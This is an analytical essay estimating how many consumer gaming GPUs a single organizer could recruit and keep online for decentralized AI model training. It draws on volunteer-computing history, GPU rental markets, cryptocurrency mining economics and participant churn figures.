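Between 2011 and 2018 the number of computers fell by an eighth, but throughput rose from 14 petaFLOPS (14 × 10^15 calculations per second) to 93 because volunteers bought better hardware. The supply of GPUs also grew. In 2011 about 41% of the computers, or 330,000, had a usable Nvidia or ATI graphics chip, and by 2018 the volunteers' computers had 560,000 GPUs between them.

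Anderson describes the volunteers' devices as mostly modern and high-end, so participation was higher among owners of good machines than the share of all PCs suggests. The 560,000 GPUs equal about 0.3% of the 183 million add-in boards that Jon Peddie Research forecasts for 2029. This comparison is rough because the dates don't match and some of the volunteers' GPUs may have been graphics circuits built into processors.

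About 30 projects shared these machines in 2018, so no single organizer had all of them. In 2006, SETI@home's 331,785 hosts were about a third of all volunteered computers and 0.03% of the world's PCs.

The expected growth in volunteer computing never came, partly because scientists lost interest. *Citizen Science in European Research Infrastructures* (2024) describes a shift from donated processor time to tasks that need people's attention, such as the protein-folding game Foldit, as the balance between crowd computing and the cost of supercomputing changed. The number of volunteer projects fell from 40 in 2011 to about 30 in 2018.

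Cost alone doesn't explain this. Anderson estimated that a petaFLOPS of volunteered computing cost a research group about $100,000 a year, compared with $42 million for the same capacity on Amazon's cloud. In his 2011 slides, he blamed poor marketing and resistance from the supercomputing community. He called single-scientist projects "a dead end" because the barriers to entry were too high, and proposed umbrella projects, such as one for a whole university.

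### Hearing about a project, joining and staying

Anderson's case for a much larger pool rests on studies suggesting that between 5% and 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part. He combined that rate with 2 billion PCs at about 3 trillion calculations per second each and an availability of 60%:

6,000 exaFLOPS × 5% to 10% × 60% = 180 to 360 exaFLOPS

An exaFLOPS is 1,000 petaFLOPS, so this estimate is about 2,000 to 4,000 times the 93 petaFLOPS that volunteers were actually providing. The calculation assumes that every PC is as fast as a current model, that every owner has heard of volunteer computing, and that nobody who joins ever leaves.

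The last of these assumptions makes a large difference. Suppose every PC owner hears about volunteer computing once in ten years, 5% to 10% of them join, and those who join stay for 91 days. A typical participant is then active for one-fortieth of the decade, so between 0.12% and 0.25% of owners take part at any moment. That is close to the 0.1% share in 2006, even though every owner in this example hears about volunteer computing.

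A pool can therefore be tiny even when the joining rate is high. By the arrival rule, doubling the average stay enlarges the pool as much as doubling the number of recruits, and it is better for training because it also reduces churn.

The joining rate may not apply to people who are harder to reach. People who read about a science project have often sought it out, so they are more likely to join than an average gamer who sees an advertisement.

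### Owners with several machines

Most SETI@home users in 2006 had one computer, but 59% of the computers belonged to users with more than one. Anderson counted 500,000 volunteers with 800,000 computers in 2011, an average of 1.6 each. If SETI@home users had the same average in 2006, about two-thirds of them had one computer and the rest averaged 2.7.

Recruitment is easier because each person brings an average of 1.6 hosts, so 1,100 new hosts a day means about 690 new people. The pool also depends on fewer people, and an owner who loses interest can remove several machines at once. The 330 machines in Pluralis-8B similarly averaged 1.9 per contributor.

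Counting hosts understates how unequal the contributions are, because computers differ in speed and running time. In Pluralis's earlier Node-0 run, the less active three-quarters of participants supplied at most 14% of the work. An organizer would therefore gain more from keeping a few hundred heavy contributors than from attracting thousands of people who try the software for an evening. But heavy contributors with several powerful cards are also the most able to earn money by renting those cards out.

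### Folding@home's surge in 2020

Volunteer computing's largest surge came at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Folding@home began simulating the proteins of the virus. *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* (2021) quotes growth from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million. Folding@home's 2.43 exaFLOPS in April 2020 was 26 times what Anderson had reported in 2018 for all volunteer projects together. The two figures may count calculations differently, so the true ratio could be quite different.

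The surge shows that participation can rise quickly when the cause is urgent and widely known. Many people were also at home with time to install the software. But even if every device was a separate computer, a million devices would be only about 0.05% of the world's PCs.

With a mean device lifetime of 91 days, keeping a million devices would have taken about 11,000 new ones a day. If the newcomers of 2020 left at the rates that Beberg and Pande measured, fewer than half remained after two months, about a fifth after six months and about 5% after a year. They may have left faster because, unlike the volunteers of 2006 to 2009, they joined in response to an emergency. Such losses would do little harm to Folding@home's independent tasks, but they would sharply slow a training run whose model was sized for a million devices.

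### The PlayStation 3 and cumulative counts

Folding@home also ran on Sony's PlayStation 3 from 2007 to 2012, which avoided several obstacles that a training run on gaming PCs would face. The consoles had nearly identical hardware, so the project needed only one version of its software, and Sony could offer it directly to owners.

Sony counted more than 15 million people who took part in Folding@home on the PlayStation 3 at some point. Beberg and Pande put the whole project, including PCs, at about 300,000 hosts in around 2009. Even if all of them had been PlayStation 3s, they would be only 2% of Sony's eventual total. Easy installation evidently brought in many people who didn't stay.

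Other projects had smaller gaps between the number who ever joined and the number active at once. In its first year, as *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) reports, Folding@home had more than 40,000 participants, who supplied 10,000 years of processor time in about 12 months. On average, then, 10,000 processors were at work. For the processor software between 2006 and 2009, the arrival rule gives the number active:

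1.3 million hosts ÷ 1,277 days × 100 days ≈ 100,000 active hosts

SETI@home drew more than 5 million volunteer computers over its lifetime, according to *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, a company that builds software for decentralized training.

| Project | Took part at any time | Active at once | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, first year | more than 40,000 people | 10,000 processors | at least 4 |
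| Folding@home processor software, 2006–2009 | 1.3 million hosts | about 100,000 hosts | 13 |
| SETI@home | more than 5 million computers | 331,785 hosts (2006) | at least 15 |
| Folding@home on PlayStation 3 | more than 15 million people | fewer than 300,000 hosts | more than 50 |

Only the first row counts processors at work. The other rows count enrolled hosts, some of which were switched off at any given moment, so their ratios would be higher if they also counted only processors at work.

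The open training runs had ratios of only about 3 to 6, partly because they were much shorter.

### What brings volunteers in and what drives them away

The surge of 2020 is good evidence that a project's purpose matters to volunteers. BOINC is also designed on that assumption. Volunteers can mark areas of science and research locations as ones they prefer or refuse to support, so someone could accept only biomedical work.

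Projects also use competition to motivate volunteers. Folding@home ranks its users by points, and *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* treats this ranking as a way to persuade people to contribute. Anderson lists leader boards and badges among BOINC's incentives. Some SETI@home volunteers even wrote faster versions of its software for particular graphics cards, and the project later adopted many of them.

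Points can also lead volunteers to do things that don't help. When Beberg and Pande cleaned their data, they removed several million host identities that had never returned finished work. Some came from failed installations or from people who lost interest at once, but several million came from volunteers who kept requesting new tasks until they got one worth more points per day. Similar behaviour in a training run would make machines join and leave constantly, so an organizer would do better to award points for long, unbroken stays.

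Cheating is another risk. BOINC grants credit only for results that pass its checks, because some volunteers would otherwise submit fake results to climb the ranking. A training run could likewise withhold points for updates that its filters reject.

Some willing volunteers never manage to contribute. In September 2009, Beberg and Pande tested a monitoring program for Storage@home, a planned project that needed to reach volunteers' computers from the internet at any time. Volunteers had to open a port on their home router, as contributors to Pluralis-8B usually would.

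Of the 234 people who registered, 192 installed the program and 169 got it fully working, at least briefly. Routers and blocks by internet providers caused most of the 28% loss. The researchers had recruited from Folding@home users with above-average technical skills, and they expected a lower success rate among the general public until they had written clear instructions. Software that connects through a relay server would avoid much of this loss, but the relay would then have to carry the training traffic.

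Among people who completed the setup, 159 computers had more than a day of measurements. About three-quarters of these were highly available, and all but a few were reachable for more than 12 hours a day, although the researchers had asked owners not to leave their machines on longer than usual. A difficult setup may partly select for committed people, which would make the loss of 28% of applicants matter less than it seems.

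The records contain much less information about why people leave. Beberg and Pande list hardware failures, reinstalled systems and volunteers quitting, but their logs don't show which of these happened in each case. Training on a graphics card is harder to ignore than BOINC's low-priority processor tasks because it makes the fans louder and interferes with games. Volunteers for a training run might therefore leave sooner than the SETI@home and Folding@home figures suggest.

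### Would people volunteer to train a model?

Scientific projects usually have a public purpose that can be explained in one sentence, and an AI model can too. The 40 volunteers who trained a Bengali language model in 2021 were helping to build a tool for a particular language, though they became less active once the model stopped improving. A company's general-purpose model would probably attract less goodwill. Microsoft may not be relying on goodwill, since its patent for training AI on idle gaming PCs includes possible rewards for owners, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026).

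Volunteer projects in machine learning have been small. MLC@Home used 8,000 computers to train many separate networks, about 2% of the number SETI@home had in 2006. Like SETI@home, it ran on BOINC and gave volunteers independent tasks, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. Its research goal may have been less appealing or less well known. The Pluralis-8B run, which trained a single large model, received join requests from only 612 internet addresses.

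CrowdGPT, a community project to train an open language model on participants' own computers, is a newer test of whether people will contribute without pay. Interest in it surged in December 2026. According to the page for its first model, *Crowd-v1*, the network has about 658 million parameters and is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use or change it. The project released the model with random weights so that all participants could start training from the same point.

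In August 2026, before the surge, the page showed 712 downloads over the previous month. If every download had been a new host, about 24 hosts a day would have been joining. With a mean lifetime of 91 days, that rate would sustain a pool of about 2,200. The true numbers were probably lower, because some people download a model out of curiosity and others download it more than once. To sustain 100,000 hosts, CrowdGPT would need new hosts to join at about 46 times the rate of 24 a day.

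The model is also so small that volunteers are hardly necessary. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per weight, or about 13 billion tokens for Crowd-v1. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to 5.2 × 10^19 operations, which a single RTX 3090 at full speed could do in about 17 days. Real training would be slower, and developers often train small models on much more text, but a few enthusiasts could still do the whole job. A large response would therefore show that people like the idea of training a model together, but not that they will put up with the long stays and heavy traffic a larger model requires.

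The number of people who join during the surge will also be a poor guide to the size of the lasting pool. If they behave like Folding@home's volunteers, 30% to 40% will leave within three weeks, and more than half within two months. The number of hosts still training in February 2027 will be a much better guide to how much unpaid computing the project can count on.

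## What it costs to keep owners online

Few owners will lend a graphics card for free, so an organizer who wants a large pool will probably have to pay. For each hour of work, the lowest payment an owner should accept is:

lowest payment = the larger of (electricity + wear + inconvenience and risk) and (best rival offer)

If another buyer offers more than the owner's own costs, the organizer has to match that offer. Otherwise, covering the costs is enough.

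An RTX 5090, the fastest current gaming card, draws up to 575 watts, and the rest of the computer might bring the total to 700. An hour at full load would then cost 7 cents at a low household price of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and 28 cents at a high price of $0.40. Training would use somewhat less electricity because the machines spend part of their time waiting for data.

Wear is harder to price. A card loses value with age whether or not it trains anything, so the cost of wear is only the extra loss that training causes. TechRadar's *You can now rent a $3000 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU* values the card at about $3,000. If constant work raises the chance of a fatal fault by 5 percentage points a year, the expected loss is $150 a year, or about 2 cents an hour. Card prices are rising, which makes a broken card more expensive to replace. *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* (Murtaza,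 2026) reports that used RTX 5080s rose 27% in price in six weeks, and *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Bendle, 2026) says new cards are still getting more expensive. Another 27% rise would add only about half a cent an hour to the expected loss on an RTX 5090.

Suppose the owner wants $1 a day, or about 4 cents an hour, for the noise, the heat and the risk of running a stranger's software. This figure is a guess, and some people would refuse at any price.

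The rival offer in this example comes from Vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out GPUs. The company reports in *How Much Money Can You Earn Renting Out Your GPU on Vast.ai?* (2026) that hosts with an RTX 5090 typically earn $0.30 to $0.60 per GPU-hour. At the 80% utilization in the company's example, the low end comes to $0.24 for each hour the machine is on offer, whether or not it is rented.

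| RTX 5090, per hour | Power at $0.10 per kWh | Power at $0.40 per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.07 | $0.28 |
| Wear | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Inconvenience and risk | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Owner's own costs | $0.13 | $0.34 |
| Best rival offer | $0.24 | $0.24 |
| Lowest acceptable payment | $0.24 | $0.34 |

The payment needed to keep owners online depends on the rival offer where electricity is cheap and on the electricity bill where it is expensive. Paying $0.10 an hour would not cover even the electricity where it costs more than about 14 cents per kWh. A computer with a mid-range card is cheaper to run. If it draws 300 watts in total, its electricity costs 3 to 12 cents an hour, depending on the local price.

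### Paying for results or for time

Many networks that use idle gaming PCs pay for completed work. FAR AI, a service recruiting owners to run AI models for customers, pays by the number of tokens a GPU processes and stops work as soon as the owner returns. This suits inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests, because a GPU that answers one request and then goes offline has still done useful work.

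A training run needs the same machines to stay online. In the Pluralis-8B run, a new machine spent about seven hours catching up before it contributed anything. If owners were paid only for results, they would earn nothing for those seven hours, and the owner of a spare machine would earn nothing while waiting for another to drop out. The organizer therefore has to pay for time online.

A flat hourly rate creates a different problem, because it pays for short visits that are useless to the run. At $0.10 an hour, a machine that stays for 10 hours does 3 hours of useful work, so each useful hour costs the organizer 33 cents. A machine that stays for 3.4 days, the average in Pluralis-8B, costs 11 cents per useful hour. It would make sense to pay a low rate at first and a higher one after a day or two, or to hold back part of the money until the owner has completed an agreed stay.

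Commercial networks already use several versions of this. On Vast.ai, a host who accepts an ordinary rental has to keep the machine available until the contract ends. RunPod, another rental company, requires a week's notice of maintenance, and its *Maintenance and reliability* warns that other interruptions lower a host's reliability score. Aethir goes further by requiring hosts to post a deposit. According to its *Slashing Mechanism*, the network penalizes downtime by taking away rewards and then part of the deposit.

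Such terms suit people who run servers. A gamer who earns $2 a day is unlikely to risk a deposit for it, or to give up playing until someone else's contract ends. Strict terms would make the pool steadier, but smaller or more expensive.

### Salad's home computers

Salad, a Utah-based company, rents out gaming PCs while their owners aren't using them. In 2022 it reported one million app downloads and 30,000 daily active nodes (participating computers), or 3% of the downloads (efactory, *Salad Raises $17 Million Series A Funding Round*). Most of the work was cryptocurrency mining.

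The number working at any one time was probably much lower than 30,000. Salad said its users had contributed a total of over 8,000 years of processing to Ethereum and other cryptocurrencies. Even if they had done all of it in the 16 months before the announcement, that would average only about 6,000 machines at a time. The network was growing quickly, so the number would have been above that average by the end of the period.

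Published figures for Salad's current size differ. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reported more than 60,000 daily active consumer GPUs in September 2026. But Salad's *The orchestration cloud* gave just over 16,000 in November, and an undated draft page on its website gives 11,000. The 60,000 figure may be out of date or count something broader. The 16,000 figure is safer, since a company has little reason to understate its own size.

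By that count, Salad has fewer active GPUs each day than it had nodes in 2022. That is about one active GPU for every 11,000 of the 183 million add-in boards in Jon Peddie Research's forecast. More than 450,000 GPUs have contributed since 2018, 28 times the number active on a given day. These figures don't show how many owners would join for better pay, because Salad can only use as many machines as its customers want to rent.

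Salad pays owners in PayPal transfers, games or gift cards. That pay has to come from customers' fees, which are $0.25 an hour for an RTX 5090, according to TechRadar, and start at $0.015 an hour for the cheapest cards. An owner whose electricity costs $0.40 per kWh would lose money running an RTX 5090 at full load even if Salad passed on the whole fee. At $0.10 per kWh, $0.015 an hour covers only 150 watts, which is less than many gaming cards use. People who accept so little may have electricity included in their rent, may want the heat, or may never have worked out the cost.

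Salad has also tested how often machines drop out. In 2025 it ran 100 copies of a program for seven days, each on a different computer, and moved a copy to another machine whenever one went offline. Salad's *Service Performance and Reliability Overview* reports 182 interruptions, while 25 copies ran for the whole week without one. The average run lasted 60 hours, but that figure is too low as a measure of how long machines stay, because 100 runs were still going when the test ended. Dividing the total running time by the number of interruptions gives a better estimate:

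100 copies × 168 hours ÷ 182 interruptions ≈ 92 hours

That is 3.8 days, close to the 3.4 days in Pluralis-8B. A quarter of the machines lasted the week, compared with about 9% for the randomly behaving SETI@home hosts. Interruptions fell from more than 45 a day to fewer than 15. Salad concludes that owners become less likely to interrupt a program that has been running steadily. Part of the decline must also come from replacing unreliable machines with better ones, as happens in any pool.

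The test used Salad's highest priority level, which costs customers more and pays owners more for long, reliable runs, so it is decent evidence that paying owners can keep home computers online for days at a time. But it covered only 100 machines, from a network that rates its nodes on past reliability. A training run that needed every available node would also have to use the unreliable ones.

Many of these machines would have trouble handling a training run's traffic. Salad says its nodes typically download at hundreds of megabits per second but sometimes upload at only tens. Half or slightly more of the nodes are in the United States and Canada, which helps reduce delay.

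### Vast.ai and professional hosts

Vast.ai has about as many GPUs as Salad, but far fewer of them are likely to be in gaming PCs. *Why Vast.ai Is Ideal for Mission-Critical Production Systems* (2026), a company post from January, reports more than 17,000 GPUs from more than 1,400 providers, an average of about 12 each, which suggests professional hosts.

The company's recruitment page, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, divides hosts into data centres, "GPU farms" with at least five servers, and "homelabs" with one to four, but gives no numbers for each group. If half of the providers were hobbyists with two GPUs each, they would own only about 8% of the GPUs. Even homelabs usually use dedicated machines, because a host has to install Linux and open ports on the router.

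Vast.ai's rules also favour professionals. It marks machines as verified after automated tests, and verified machines appear higher in customers' search results. According to *Understanding Verification*, the tests typically favour machines that are online at least 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. A server with eight RTX 5090s has a much better chance of being verified than a computer with one. Another company page, *Verification stages*, says that a new machine starts with a low reliability score, which rises the longer it stays online, so a gamer who takes the computer back every evening could never get a good score.

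Customers pay for that reliability. CCIR's *Vast.ai Observatory*, a small independent price tracker, found in May 2026 that verified RTX 4090s cost about twice as much as unverified ones. Any machine that passes the tests can qualify as verified under Vast.ai's rules, although CCIR describes verified hosts as audited data centres. Even so, SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* described the machines its analysts rented through Vast.ai as unpredictable in reliability and performance.

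Current prices are easy to find but hard to interpret. The table shows what customers would pay to rent an RTX 5090. The April prices come from MiningBoard's price comparison page, *Rent RTX 5090*, and the 31 May prices come from *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026).

| Marketplace | Price per hour |
|---|---|
| Clore.ai, April 2026 | $0.20 |
| Vast.ai, April 2026 | $0.27 |
| TensorDock, April 2026 | $0.54 |
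| io.net, April 2026 | $0.85 |
| Vast.ai, cheapest offer on 31 May 2026 | $0.30 |
| Vast.ai, median offer on 31 May 2026 | $1.20 |

Vast.ai charges customers about 25% more than hosts receive, so a median offer of $1.20 would pay the host $0.96. Hosts typically earn much less, $0.30 to $0.60, probably because customers rent the cheap machines first and leave the expensive ones on the list. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) also distinguishes asking prices from completed deals, and the price feed it studies contains only asking prices. The median offer therefore probably overestimates what owners need.

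### Fake GPUs

Paying people for time online gives them a reason to register fake machines. In April 2024, the GPU rental network io.net was about to issue a cryptocurrency token, and suppliers expected a share for having their GPUs connected. The network's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect in one surge, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

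The GPU network io.net had published a count of more than half a million nodes. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* describes how io.net ran tests that left 120,000 "verified" nodes, found that people had gamed that number too, and settled on about 12,000 real GPUs. The first count was more than 40 times too high. An organizer without good checks who paid each of those 500,000 nodes $0.10 an hour would have spent about $1.2 million a day, almost all of it on machines that didn't exist.

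A fake machine can't produce useful training updates, so the organizer can pay a host only for time when its work passes checks. But the checks have to test the training itself. Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched in about March 2026, pays people for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in neural networks, and promotes this as useful AI work. Its software checks that the arithmetic is correct but not that the numbers came from an AI model. Basu found no sign of AI code in the most popular mining program, which appears to multiply random numbers.

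### Ethereum mining

The largest paid recruitment of GPUs was for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Until September 2022, miners earned Ethereum by repeating a calculation called a hash, which graphics cards did well. The hash rate, the network's total number of hashes per second, gives a rough estimate of how many cards were mining.

A week before mining ended, the network did 874 trillion hashes per second, which was 18.6% below its peak a few months earlier, as Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023), in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, report. The peak was therefore about 1,074 trillion. A typical mid-range card of the time, such as the RTX 3060 Ti, managed about 60 million:

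1,074 trillion ÷ 60 million ≈ 18 million cards

The total was 36 million cards if the average card was an older one with half that speed, or 11 million if the average speed was closer to 100 million hashes per second. A small part of the hash rate came from specialized mining machines rather than graphics cards.

It is unclear how many of the cards were in farms. Most miners joined pools, which combine the work of many people and share the rewards, so the public records mainly identify pools rather than owners. But a large share of the cards probably belonged to people who had bought them to mine. Kiffer and colleagues cite an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10% of all GPUs made between October 2020 and March 2022. Farms could put many cards in one cheap computer and run them all day where electricity was cheap.

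In early September 2022, near the end of Ethereum mining, miners earned only about 6 cents per card per hour, excluding transaction fees. They received 2 ether per block, with about 6,400 blocks a day. At roughly $1,600 per ether, that was about $20 million a day, divided among some 15 million cards. Ether had lost two-thirds of its value since November 2021, yet the hash rate had fallen less than a fifth from its peak. Miners had already bought their cards, so they had reason to continue as long as their income exceeded their electricity bill.

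On 15 September, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't use mining. At least 41% of its hash rate moved almost at once to other cryptocurrencies, where the total rewards were much smaller. Five months later, the reward for the same amount of work was about one-eighth of what Ethereum had paid, and supply had fallen roughly in proportion, with at least 12% of the old hash rate still running. That is equivalent to about 1.7 million cards, each computing 60 million hashes a second and earning less than a cent an hour.

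An income of less than a cent an hour wouldn't cover a GPU's electricity in most homes. Kiffer and colleagues found forum posts from miners who kept mining because they hoped prices would rise, used the heat or believed in the project. Others rented out their GPUs on marketplaces. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, switched their GPUs to AI and scientific computing, though both reported major losses.

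Ethereum mining kept millions of cards working for a few cents an hour, but a training run couldn't easily do the same. Mining needed little network traffic, and a card could stop at any moment without affecting the others. Ethereum also paid miners for seven years, long enough for people to buy hardware for it. A 100-day training run at $0.10 an hour would pay $240 per card, too little to justify buying one for $3,000, so the organizer would have to recruit people who already own cards.

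### Pearl's effect on rental prices

Pearl offers a more recent measure of what payment can attract. By the end of May 2026, Basu estimates, the network had the computing power of 320,000 RTX 3090s. It paid out about $1.63 million a day at the June price of its coin:

$1.63 million ÷ 320,000 ÷ 24 hours ≈ $0.21 per hour

The true number of cards was probably lower, because many were faster than an RTX 3090. Basu sorted 8,012 machines in one mining pool by speed, and their average speed works out to about twice that of an RTX 3090. If the rest of the network was similar, it used about 160,000 cards.

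More than 95% of the 8,012 machines had consumer-class cards, judging by their speed. But all the machines belonged to the pool's top 15 miners, who averaged more than 500 each, so the operators were hardly typical gamers. The sample covers only these large operators, so it doesn't show how many people mined on a single PC.

Some miners rented their GPUs, which pushed up prices for everyone else. On Vast.ai, the share of cheaper GPUs in use rose from 57% to 94% after Pearl's launch, and their average price rose by 38%. The largest jump followed the public release of a popular mining program on 15 May. Within two weeks, the median price of an RTX 3090 rose from $0.145 to $0.276 an hour, after changing little for six months.

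General demand for AI explains part of the increase. Prices for data-centre GPUs, which few people used for Pearl, rose by about 15% over the same period. Basu therefore attributes 23 percentage points of the 38% to Pearl, assuming that prices for both kinds of GPU would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Basu estimates that miners rented about 740 of the roughly 2,000 cheaper machines on Vast.ai. If demand for fewer than a thousand machines can raise prices by a fifth or more, an organizer trying to rent hundreds of thousands would quickly run out of offers at today's rates. The marketplaces are too small to supply a training run of that size, so most of the machines would have to come from new owners.

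Whether Pearl's miners made money is uncertain. In Basu's model, an RTX 3090 rented at $0.20 an hour roughly broke even in June, and cheaper cards made a profit. But Basu's eight-hour test earned coins worth about $0.95 for $5.70 in rent. The coin's price had risen from $0.30 to $1.70 and fallen to $0.61 within ten days in May, and Basu suggests that some miners were really betting on its price. An organizer could also pay in a new token to save cash, but many owners would leave if its price fell, possibly in the middle of the training run.

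### Competition for idle cards

Companies that sell inference increasingly want the same consumer GPUs. *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026) lists the RTX 5090 and 4090 first among popular GPUs on Vast.ai, ahead of data-centre chips. Civitai, an image-generation site, uses more than 600 of Salad's GPUs to make 10 million images a day. Tom's Hardware describes two startups, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, that want to pay owners of gaming PCs to run small open models. Far Labs advertises a 233% return on electricity costs, but this is its own estimate, and Tom's Hardware considers the profitability of such schemes unproven.

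Inference also suits owners better than training does. Owners can stop at any time without disrupting other machines, and a small model doesn't need much upload speed. The organizer of a training run would have to pay extra to make up for its stricter terms. But a training run has work for every hour, while an inference service may leave a machine unpaid when demand is low. A steady $0.24 an hour earns as much as $0.30 an hour for 80% of the time, and some owners would prefer the certainty.

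Owners with valuable cards can switch quickly to work that pays more. Basu describes a miner who moved five RTX 5090s from an inference rental service to Pearl and reported earning $220 a day, or about $1.80 per card per hour. During a 100-day run, a boom like that could draw away many of the best machines within days. The organizer would need either contracts covering the whole run or enough money to raise what it pays owners.

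More owners are also finding uses for their cards at home. Vast.ai's page *Rent RTX 5090 GPUs* lists models that run on a single RTX 5090, including one built for local agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Mainelli (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, expects more AI computing to move onto people's own devices. A card that runs its owner's coding agent overnight isn't idle while the owner sleeps. If a local model replaces a $100-a-month subscription, it is worth about 14 cents an hour, averaged over the whole month. An owner who has to give it up for a training run will want at least that much on top of the electricity.

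The startup SPAN plans to install servers with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs at people's houses and subsidize the residents' electricity and internet access in return, according to Ars Technica's *The newest AI boom pitch* (2026). It planned a trial in 100 homes for 2026. This gives companies that want computing power in private homes an alternative to recruiting gamers, with hardware they control, though it doesn't take any gaming cards off the market.

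### The bill for a million GPUs

Keeping one million GPUs online for 100 days takes 2.4 billion GPU-hours. At $0.10 an hour, the bill is:

1,000,000 GPUs × 24 hours × 100 days × $0.10 = $240 million

The total rises in proportion to the rate.

| Payment per GPU-hour | Total for 100 days | What the rate corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| $0.06 | $144 million | Ethereum mining on a mid-range card, September 2022 |
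| $0.10 | $240 million | Electricity for an RTX 5090 PC at 14 cents per kWh |
| $0.21 | $504 million | Pearl's payout per RTX 3090 equivalent |
| $0.34 | $816 million | An RTX 5090 owner's costs where power is expensive |
| $0.60 | $1.44 billion | The top of Vast.ai's typical range for RTX 5090 hosts |

These totals cover only the owners' pay. If machines stay for 92 hours, as in Salad's test, and spend seven of them catching up, the organizer has to pay for about 8% more hours to keep a million machines doing useful work. If a marketplace also added 25% to the owners' pay, the total would rise from $240 million to about $324 million, not counting spare machines or fraud.

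A larger problem is that a million owners won't all accept the same rate. People with free electricity or an interest in the project might join for 5 cents. Higher rates would bring in owners with cheap power next, then those with expensive power or better offers, and finally those who dislike the noise or distrust the software.

Suppose the million owners fall into four equal groups that would accept no less than 5, 10, 20 and 35 cents an hour. If the organizer could pay each group its minimum, the average would be 17.5 cents and the total $420 million. But owners who would accept 5 cents have no reason to say so when others are getting 35. If the organizer pays everyone the same rate, it has to pay 35 cents to keep all four groups, for a total of $840 million.

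Stopping at 750,000 owners would cost $360 million, because the rate could stay at 20 cents an hour. The last 250,000 owners add $480 million, or 80 cents for each hour they work. They receive 35 cents of that, and the rest raises the pay of the other 750,000, who would have stayed for less.

The organizer could reduce this by setting each country's rate according to local electricity prices, though some owners would pretend to live where the rate is highest. Asking owners to bid for places would help too. Cryptocurrencies avoid the problem by fixing the total payout instead of the hourly rate, so each new miner lowers the others' pay. The organizer of a training run could likewise divide a fixed $2.4 million a day among owners, but would then have no control over how many machines joined.

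Data-centre prices limit how high the rate can go. An RTX 5090 has about a fifth of the peak speed of an H100 for this kind of work. At the 63% efficiency of Pluralis-8B, it does about 13% as much training per hour as an H100. RunPod charged $2.99 an hour for an H100 in July 2026, so an organizer who could rent at that price would have no financial reason to pay more than about 40 cents an hour for an RTX 5090. The limit falls to about 20 cents if the organizer can rent an H100 for $1.47, the lowest price Basu found on Vast.ai. That is less than either payment in the worked example. Gaming PCs at 24 to 34 cents an hour would therefore save little money and might cost more, so the organizers most likely to pay for them are those who can't get enough data-centre GPUs or don't want to be seen renting them.

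## What share one organizer could marshal at once

An estimate of the simultaneous share needs a figure for the installed base. Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, forecasts 193 million add-in boards by 2030, which rounds to 200 million. A simple calculation is then:

200 million cards × 10% eligible × 0.1% to 1% recruited × 60% available = 12,000 to 120,000 GPUs

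One organizer would have between 0.006% and 0.06% of the world's cards computing at the same moment.

The estimate of 193 million may be too high, because it was based on sales falling by 2.5% a year. By November, Jon Peddie Research expected them to fall by 9.1% a year, from 44.8 million boards in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028. The firm blames the latest drop partly on memory prices, which demand from AI companies has pushed up. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out gaming laptops, which would raise it. An error of a quarter in either direction would matter little, because the other inputs are much less certain.

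### Low, middle and high cases

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed base | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million |
| Eligible fraction | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Recruited fraction | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Availability fraction | 35% | 60% | 70% |
| GPUs computing at once | 2,100 | 36,000 | 280,000 |
| Simultaneous share | 0.001% | 0.018% | 0.14% |

In the low case, the organizer accepts 16 GB cards and relaxes the other Pluralis-8B requirements, but keeps all machines in one region. The middle case drops the regional limit and adds some cards with 12 GB, and the high case also adds 8 GB cards.

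The low recruitment case, 0.1%, is the share of the world's PCs that owners had volunteered for any project in 2006. The middle case, 0.3%, matches the share of GPUs that BOINC volunteers had in 2018, although about 30 projects split them. No volunteer project has come close to the high case, 1%, which would probably require paying owners or using software they already have.

The 35% for availability describes owners who install the software and otherwise change nothing. Committed owners manage 60% to 70%.

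Even the low case assumes that recruitment goes fairly well. Pluralis-8B had only about 24 gaming cards connected in late June 2026, partly because it limited the number of places. An unknown organizer could easily end up with dozens of cards rather than thousands.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case of 36,000 GPUs and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | GPUs at once | High ÷ low |
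|---|---|---|---|
| Installed base | 150 to 250 million | 27,000 to 45,000 | 1.7 |
| Availability fraction | 35% to 70% | 21,000 to 42,000 | 2 |
| Eligible fraction | 3% to 20% | 10,800 to 72,000 | 6.7 |
| Recruited fraction | 0.1% to 1% | 12,000 to 120,000 | 10 |

Recruitment matters most over these ranges, but eligibility would matter more if the organizer copied the Pluralis-8B rules exactly. Only about 0.1% of cards would then qualify within one region, and the middle case would fall from 36,000 GPUs to 360. An organizer can rewrite the entry rules, with extra engineering and some loss of speed, but can't decide how many people want to join.

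The inputs also affect one another. An organizer who recruits 1% of eligible owners has to reach well beyond enthusiasts, to people who probably leave their computers on for less of the day. With 1% recruited but only 35% available, the total is 70,000 rather than 120,000.

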